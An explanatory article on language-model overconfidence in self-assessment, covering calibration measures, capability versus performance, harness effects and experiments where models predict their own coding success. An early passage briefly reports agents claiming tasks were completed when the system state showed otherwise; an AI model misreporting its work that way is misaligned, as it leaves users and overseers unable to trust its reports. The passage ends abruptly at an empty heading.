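# Overconfidence in Self-Assessment: How Language Models and Other Learners Mistake Success for Superior Capability

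## Judging one's own performance

Self-assessment is a learner's own estimate of how well it will do, is doing, or has done on a task. The learner may be a person, a company or a computer program, but most of the recent experiments concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software for a user, might complete nine easy repairs from a list of bug reports and then describe itself as an expert programmer.

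That description depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the work succeeded and all nine bugs are gone. The second is that this success reflects a stable capability, which the agent would show again on other bugs. The third is that the agent is more capable than most others, since that is part of what "expert" means.

For the success itself, the agent's word is weak evidence. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, discuss agents that reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise. Suppose, though, that independent tests confirm all nine repairs. That settles performance, what the agent did on this occasion, and leaves open its capability, what it can reliably do under stated conditions. Nine easy repairs are evidence about easy repairs. The comparison with others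 needs information the agent may not have at all, namely how other agents or human programmers would have done on the same nine bugs. If nearly all of them would have fixed nine out of nine, the result has no bearing on who is better. (Psychologists call an inflated view of one's success rate overestimation, an inflated view of one's rank overplacement, and unwarranted certainty overprecision.)

A success can also have more than one source. The agent may be good at tracing an error message back to its cause. The environment may have made the task easier, if the bug reports named the faulty file and a ready-made test flagged every wrong attempt. The agent may also have been lucky, since one that fixes bugs of this kind three times in four will still fix nine in a row about once in thirteen attempts. Most real successes combine ability, help from the environment and luck, and you can't tell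 from a record of nine out of nine how much each contributed.

There is good evidence that language models overestimate their own success, but researchers have hardly tested whether this happens because the models credit earlier successes to themselves.

### Getting an estimate out of a model

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token and drawing from those probabilities. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and loops until the task is over. So when an agent reports "I fixed nine bugs", the "I" could mean the model alone or the model and its harness. If the harness ran the tests and fed the errors back to the model, some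 of the credit belongs to code that the model's developers may never have seen.

Experimenters commonly obtain a self-assessment from a language model either by asking it to state a number ("How likely is it that you will solve this?") or by reading the probabilities it assigns to particular tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used the second method and is the historical starting point for research on whether language models can assess their own knowledge. It studied models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and defined two quantities that later studies still build on.

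P(True) is a model's estimate, made after it answers a question, that its answer is right. The model is given the question again with its answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability it puts on "(A)". P(IK), short for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. To produce this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, marked them, and trained an extra output on the model to predict whether an answer would be correct.

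A model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, may partly reflect how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the question's difficulty from the model's own knowledge by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model therefore gave higher estimates on the questions that only it answered correctly, but only by about five to seven percentage points. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may be an estimate of how hard the question is.

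The estimate also changed with the information in the prompt, as it should. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the same model's P(IK) to 78%.

The timing of the question matters more with agents, because a task can run for many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to estimate the probability of success before, during and after each of 100 software repairs. Before the work, the estimator could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the attempt so far at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the finished code change (the patch). The estimator and the agent doing the repair were separate runs of the same model,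 so "self" here means the model, not a single run of it.

A model's advance estimate of its own performance can easily be contaminated if the model works on the task before giving the estimate. Reasoning models write out hidden working before they reply, and on a short programming problem that working can include the whole solution. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) therefore sets the reasoning allowance to zero in its single-step experiments, so those results describe the models without one of their main strengths.

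Van Duijn and colleagues point out that stated numbers and token probabilities measure different things. For agents, researchers have little choice but to use stated numbers, because no single token stands for "this repair will pass the tests". But a model might produce "80%" just because people often write "80%", with no link to anything that guides its behaviour. Barkan and colleagues checked this by offering models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, and the choices were roughly those of a rational decision-maker who believed those probabilities. This is decent evidence that stated numbers are linked to what guides a model's behaviour, at least for coding tasks and the models in that study.

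Psychologists call all of this metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the word for language models, and they report the view that such systems have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text. Researchers can measure metacognition without settling that dispute if they define it as self-monitoring that an experimenter can score against outcomes. This definition implies nothing about consciousness, and van Duijn and colleagues likewise treat metacognition and consciousness as separable in principle.

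### The measures

Suppose a model attempts $N$ tasks. For task $i$ it gives a probability of success $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The simplest measure is the **overconfidence gap**, the mean prediction minus the success rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive gap means overestimation. Both Kaddour and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues report the gap. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that is far too sure on half its tasks and far too doubtful on the rest can have a gap of zero.

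**Calibration** is a stricter requirement. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines it as agreement between confidence and success rate at every confidence level $t$. For example, a model should succeed at 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence.

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = t) = t \quad \text{for all } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

No finite set of tasks can test this exactly, so researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average prediction with its success rate. The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average mismatch, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin $B_m$:

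$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\,\bigr|$$

Researchers choose how to bin predictions when they calculate expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The same predictions can score differently under the two schemes, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

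**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities of success to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

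A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 when the task was to supply the missing last word of a passage.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

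A model that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The score combines calibration and discrimination, which makes it convenient for ranking models but bad for diagnosing them. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) recommends splitting it into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, a formula long standard in weather forecasting. Reliability is the calibration error in squared form. Resolution measures how far the success rates of the different bins lie from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate, so the model's predictions cannot change it.

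Developers seldom publish any of these figures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reviewed the technical reports for major model releases since OpenAI's GPT-4, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics. Most of what outsiders know about models' self-assessment comes from separate studies.

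### Two models, ten tasks

Two hypothetical models, Flat and Split, each solve four tasks out of ten. Flat estimates a 40% chance of success on every task. Split estimates 90% on the four tasks it goes on to solve and 60% on the six it fails.

| | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Mean prediction | 40% | 72% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 32 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
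| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Flat's average confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Its four successes and six failures make 24 success-failure pairs, all of them ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Split gives the success higher confidence in all 24 pairs but overstates its success rate by 32 points. Its calibration error is larger than this gap because Split is slightly underconfident on the tasks it solves (90% where the truth was 100%), and this offsets part of its overconfidence when the gap is calculated.

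Split's Brier score is slightly better than Flat's, and Manokhin's formula shows why. Flat has a reliability term of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24. Split has a poor reliability term of 0.22, but its resolution of 0.24 completely cancels the uncertainty.

Which model is more useful depends on the job. A manager who wants to know how many of the next hundred similar repairs will work should use Flat, because its estimate of 40 is about right, while Split's would be 72. A manager with time to check only six of the ten repairs by hand should use Split and check those marked 60%, since Flat's estimates don't show which repairs to check.

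### Why the two faults need different cures

Split's numbers are on the wrong scale, and replacing 90% with 100% and 60% with 0% lowers the Brier score from 0.22 to zero. Ten tasks are too few to make such a correction trustworthy. In practice, researchers fit it on one set of tasks with known outcomes and test it on another. This procedure is called recalibration. Platt scaling, a common version, passes every estimate through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling uses only one. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature setting largely corrected this on three tests.

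The same recalibration does not improve Flat. As *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out, recalibrated scores cannot distinguish answers that started with the same score. Recalibration could only replace Flat's 40% with another number for all ten tasks, and 40% was already the best single choice. Manokhin's comparison of 21 classifiers includes a real example of Flat, a method that always predicts the overall rate. It ranked first for calibration and last for discrimination.

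Models less extreme than Flat face the same limit. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so recalibrating them with a strictly increasing curve does not change it; *proxymate* (2026) contains a short proof. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of language models while AUROC moved by at most 0.003, and only because separate curves were fitted to two halves of the data. A user can therefore use recalibration to set the cut-off for calling in a human, but, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes, it cannot change which of two confidence scores is better. Improving weak discrimination takes new information, which could come from a closer look at the code, a different question, or further training.

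Kaddour and colleagues saw both situations when they told agents reviewing finished patches to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success against a true rate of 35%. The prompt lowered its estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, which is a change of scale. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews corrected the scale far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But it left their AUROC at 0.58, so the rescaled reviews would still be a poor guide to which patches to reject. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the prompt lowered estimates by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That looks like new information, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

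## What a capability is and how it differs from performance

Calibration, AUROC and the other measures compare a model's estimates with its results on particular tasks, so they score its predictions of its performance. An agent that calls itself an expert programmer is making a claim about its capability, which can differ from its performance. A model can pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability.

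The distinction comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. People who know the grammar can still make false starts, change plans mid-sentence and lose track of long sentences. Chomsky added that speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong, though they can be useful evidence. The same caution applies to a model's description of its own abilities.

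### From infants to machines

Developmental psychologists found the distinction useful because infants can't explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies who drop their favourite toys. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To find out which, experimenters showed infants puppet performances in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

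Firestone asks for the same care in comparing people with machines. An experimenter can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a suitable version of the task. For example, image-recognition networks made the seemingly bizarre mistake of labelling patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "none of these". When experimenters made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so at least some of the difference between people and networks came from the answer format.

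### When failure hides a competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, which avoids any dispute about whether a model "knows" things. They object that researchers readily suspect a model's successes but take its failures at face value. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor, outside the competence itself, that may lower a model's score and cause it to fail.

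An auxiliary task demand is an extra skill that a test requires. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested grammar by asking models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. The models often did better with the second method, so some of them tracked the grammar but failed at the separate task of judging which sentence was better.

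A computational bottleneck is a shortage of processing. A model that must answer at once is roughly like a student doing a long sum in their head, and letting it write out intermediate steps is like giving the student pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf also ran a model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times. The test sentence described someone putting glow sticks into mason jars and needing larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more, it favoured "glow sticks".

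Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another. Researchers trained small models on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The models formed a general method for these sums but still did badly on new ones because answers memorised earlier in training interfered. Scores on new sums improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

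### A conditional account of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". On their fuller version, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, the outputs that are best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed across suitable questions. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of drawing words from the model's probabilities, and any surrounding software.

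Saying that a model is "trying" to add, in this sense, is a hypothesis about what it is doing, which an experimenter can test by changing the input. It doesn't imply will or intention. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay at 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had opened with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model's answer would still be right, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed. The model would only be repeating a number, so its correct answer would be no evidence that it can add.

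To evaluate a model this way, an experimenter runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and measures how often the rest succeed. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under any one set. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain why safety training can make a model produce hate speech far less often without removing the ability. On their account, the model tries less but would succeed as well as before if it tried.

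Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with training so effective that no prompt could ever make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have a realistic chance of producing some output that would lead to success.

### Five hard cases

On both accounts, a memorised answer doesn't count as a capability. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set is poor evidence of causal reasoning. The remedy is to ask new questions of the same type, but outsiders often can't find out whether a question was in the training data, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on AI model evaluation. Trading tests have the same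 weakness, since a model may remember what past markets did. Memory can be enough for a particular job, though. Someone who has memorised every vase that an auction house handles can sort its forgeries from its originals, but can't judge an unfamiliar vase. Harding and Sharadin call this kind of skill a deployment-specific ability.

BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule would accept "the lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "the judge thanked the lawyer". BERT's performance fell when researchers wrote items on which such rules give the wrong answer.

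More recent models show the same problem. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes an experiment with puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the text version of the puzzles. A stated rule need not be the one a model used, but in this experiment the rules almost always matched the grids produced. When given the puzzles as images, the models did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

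A method can be unusual without being a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model could be able to add even if it used a procedure no human uses, as long as the procedure worked in general. Whether a learner finds a general method or a shortcut depends partly on its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others.

**A task solved only with a particular tool or prompt.** Every language model needs some prompt, so a model that needs a good one can still have the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Tools are harder to classify. If a model multiplies large numbers only with a calculator, the two together can multiply, but whether the model can depends on whether the calculator counts as part of it. Harding and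 Sharadin treat tools as background conditions, though they regard this choice as largely a convention and accept that very elaborate surrounding software may amount to a new model. The simplest approach is to name the tool when claiming the capability.

An agent can fail a task because its token limit is too low. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens. To check whether budgets had been too small, METR plotted scores at different levels of token use, counting every run still unfinished at a given level as a failure. A run that succeeds after six million tokens therefore counts as a failure at five million, though the agent did the same work. Limits on computer memory can have a similar effect. When Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six levels of computing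 resources, success rates rose as the resource limits were loosened. According to both accounts, an agent stopped early may well have the capability, but a user who can only afford five million tokens still doesn't get the work done.

**One success in a hundred attempts.** A program that picked every word at random would eventually produce any correct answer, so a single success proves little. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a threshold for reliable solving. A 1% success rate falls below any sensible threshold for a single attempt. But if each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

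$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. If software can recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can, then the model, the checker and 300 attempts form a reliable system. Without a checker, the user has to search through 300 answers, most of them wrong.

The two accounts may disagree about a model in which another process suppresses a sound method 99 times in 100. Millière and Rathkopf could still credit the model with competence. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, so retraining it to remove the interference produces a different model. On their account, if no prompt or other outside condition makes the original reliable, it lacks the capability.

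Solving a problem once in a hundred attempts is different from solving the same one of a hundred problems on every attempt, which may reflect a narrow but solid skill. For similar reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. A single failure might come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer.

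### Can every failure be excused?

A sceptic can object that this way of thinking makes any claim about a model's capabilities impossible to refute. If the model fails, someone defending the claim can blame the prompt, the budget or some interfering process. Harding and Sharadin's definition looks especially vulnerable to this objection, because it requires only some set of conditions under which the model succeeds, and there is always another prompt to try.

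An excuse for a failure is a claim about its cause, and needs evidence of its own. A dispute over letter puzzles shows what kind. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models could match or beat the average person at analogies such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'pqrs' change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse while people did about as well as before. Webb and colleagues answered that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. That could be true, and an experimenter can test it by measuring counting separately, then supplying the positions and leaving the model to work out the analogy.

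*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, turns this idea into a measurement. It defines a model's capability on a task $X$ as its probability of success when the experimenter sets the prerequisites to a chosen state $a$:

$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = \Pr\bigl(X = 1 \mid do(\text{prerequisites} = a)\bigr)$$

The "do" means that the experimenter intervenes rather than just observes. Natural capability is the success rate with nothing supplied, intrinsic capability is the rate with correct prerequisites supplied, and resilience capability is the rate with false ones. Suppose a model solves 30% of the rearranged puzzles unaided. If it solves 85% when given the correct positions, counting was the main obstacle. If it solves only 35%, counting explains few of its failures. The test is valid only if the supplied positions don't give away the answer.

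Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Poor visual acuity couldn't explain the result, and neither could the answer format, since people and networks had the same two options. Firestone concedes that a future test might reveal the ability. A finding that a system lacks a capability is always provisional, but it becomes stronger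 with each alternative explanation researchers rule out.

Saying that a model wasn't trying could also become an excuse for its failures. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by having evaluators choose the test for trying in advance, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

Mechanistic interference is the hardest excuse to judge. A critic might say that if other processes keep disrupting a method, the network's competence is just fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can sometimes isolate the sound method inside the network and show that it works. That is a good answer about what the network has learned, but the model still can't do the job for someone who needs correct sums today.

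### One model, two sets of tools

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code. Researchers at Princeton ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it in late 2025 with CORE-Agent, their own standard harness, and the model scored 42%. With Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, it scored 78%, as Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researchers then corrected grading errors and removed one task that had become impossible, which raised the score to 95%. The harness did not help every model equally:

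| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four with one harness and last with the other. Its score drops by only four of the 45 tasks, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists a single run for each result, so this could be chance. Opus 4.5 gains 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The leaderboard also shows that Opus 4.5's better result cost about half as much as its worse one. Kapoor is unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

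Differences are not always this large. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points. But tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold, so a tight token limit could have made the gap much larger. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 18 models on several benchmarks and found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, after allowing for benchmark and price. That comparison is rough because most of the harnesses were used on only one benchmark.

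### What "Can I do this?" leaves open

Suppose Opus 4.5 had predicted a 75% success rate on CORE-Bench Hard. The same prediction from the same model would have been overconfident by 33 points with CORE-Agent, underconfident by 3 points with Claude Code, and underconfident by 20 points with Claude Code after the grading corrections.

The question "Can I do this?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the type of task. For example, a coding agent that fixes a certain kind of bug 30% of the time has an 83% chance of fixing it at least once in five independent attempts. If the agent assumes that it can run the tests and try again, 83% is a sensible estimate. An experimenter who scores that estimate against a single attempt will record an overconfidence gap of 53 percentage points. A better question would be "What is the probability that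 your first submitted patch will pass the hidden tests, if you can run code and use up to two million tokens?" Experimenters could measure how much of the gap comes from vague questions by asking both versions and comparing the answers.

Vague questions can't explain all of the overconfidence that researchers have found. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex was far too optimistic even about finished patches. The model could read the patch and didn't have to guess its budget or number of attempts, though it might have misjudged how strict the tests were.

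## How well language models predict their own success

Barkan and colleagues avoided most of this vagueness. They showed a model one programming problem, told it not to solve it yet, and asked it to reply with only the percentage chance that it would solve the problem correctly in a single attempt. To encourage caution without telling the model to lower its estimate, they warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The same model attempted the problem in a separate run.

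### Predictions before a task

Barkan and colleagues tested three families of models, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which involves writing one Python function. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. For most of the models, though, the estimates distinguished solved tasks from failed ones better than chance (AUROC above 0.5).

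More capable language models are not always better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up the ranking, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The Claude models were catching up, though, since most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

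### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues also used the contract experiment described earlier to test whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine of the $1 contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and was told whether the function had passed. All of this stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from its record without any change to its parameters. The researchers even stated in the instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

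To give every model a 50% chance of success on every contract, Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They adjusted the sets for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, make $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences, and each model went through all 512.

If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

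$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does accepting at random. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of what it was offered by the fifth contract, as a model with perfect foresight would, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and the AUROC of several smaller models got worse with experience.

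Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It had some of that ability from the start, but it was accepting too many contracts to benefit from it. For example, a model that accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 85% of unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of solvable contracts and 30% of unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents, even though it ranks the tasks in the same order as before.

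Its stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. No model brought its average prediction down to 50%, although half the contracts were beyond it. This is the closest that Barkan and colleagues come to the question of how models interpret their own record, and it doesn't settle the matter. The models may have put their wins down to skill and their losses down to unusually hard tasks, but nobody asked them to explain the results. They may also have just started with high estimates and given the record too little weight. (Developers can also train a model to predict its failures, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), instead of relying on the prompt.)

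### Sensible choices, inflated estimates

The models' choices followed their stated estimates. To measure how closely, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off at each running total of winnings, such as an estimate of 70%, above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

The cut-offs also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off $p$, a rational agent doesn't mind whether it accepts or declines. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on having won $w$ dollars in total, then

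$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If utility is scaled so that $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, an agent with nothing won so far and a cut-off of 50% has $u(-1)=-1$, so losing a dollar matters as much as winning one. With a cut-off of 70%, $u(-1)$ is about $-2.3$, so the loss matters more than twice as much as the gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

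This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. Any cut-offs between 0% and 100% lead to a $u$ that rises with wealth, so under this equation almost any consistent model appears to prefer more money to less. The real finding is that the models were consistent, but that may be simply because each model wrote its estimate before its decision in the same reply, so the estimate was already in the text when it decided.

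Still, if choices follow estimates this closely, the estimates are the likely reason for the poor profits. If a model estimates its chances at 80% when they are really 40%, its expected profit on a contract is 60 cents by its own estimate, but it will lose 20 cents on average. Accepting is the right decision given that estimate. Risk aversion may also explain how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates led to a large drop in acceptances. If many estimates lie just above a high cut-off, lowering them slightly puts many below it.

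Both experiments ran reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to the same models in normal use. Neither experiment compared the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues in which language models predicted their own success about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. Collecting human predictions for long programming tasks would cost far more.

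### Estimates during a task

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used tasks too long for a model to solve in its hidden reasoning, so they could leave reasoning on. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems in which an agent must find and fix a fault in existing code. Five OpenAI and five Anthropic models, four of them with reasoning switched on, had up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the fault. Barkan and colleagues told the models that the accuracy of these estimates counted, not whether the fix worked.

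Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models got to know the code, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose over the task for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. For the Sonnet models it rose at first and then fell below its starting point, because they quickly gained confidence on the faults they would fix but also slowly gained confidence on the ones they wouldn't. The four reasoning models were no better than the rest on either overconfidence or discrimination, and some were worse.

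One possible explanation is that each command an agent runs and each file it edits looks like progress, whether or not its approach is right. But this can't be the full explanation, since the estimates in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues fell when the estimator saw partial work.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, offer another reason why estimates made partway through are poor. They asked five open-weight models to answer questions that needed long web searches or expert knowledge, and to state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average AUROC of these statements was no higher than 0.60. It was still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Measures based on token probabilities did no better at any stage, and combining several measures didn't help.

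Li and colleagues think the cause is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% while it searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and 55% after two changes of approach. Its confidence rose to 85% and then 95% after it found the right man, Francis L. Bartels. The early figures were for searches the agent later gave up, so they had little to do with the final answer.

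In the hardest web-search set, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average was more than eight per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern was the same for easy and hard questions. However, steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the timing alone doesn't prove that changing direction caused the difference. Whatever the cause, Li and colleagues got better results by letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence was low than by interrupting it partway.

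Language models can also overestimate their progress during a task. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models carried out tasks as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Before starting, they generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. As they worked, their estimated progress rose faster than their actual progress, and late in the task all eight models' estimates were too high, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

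### Models from the second half of 2026

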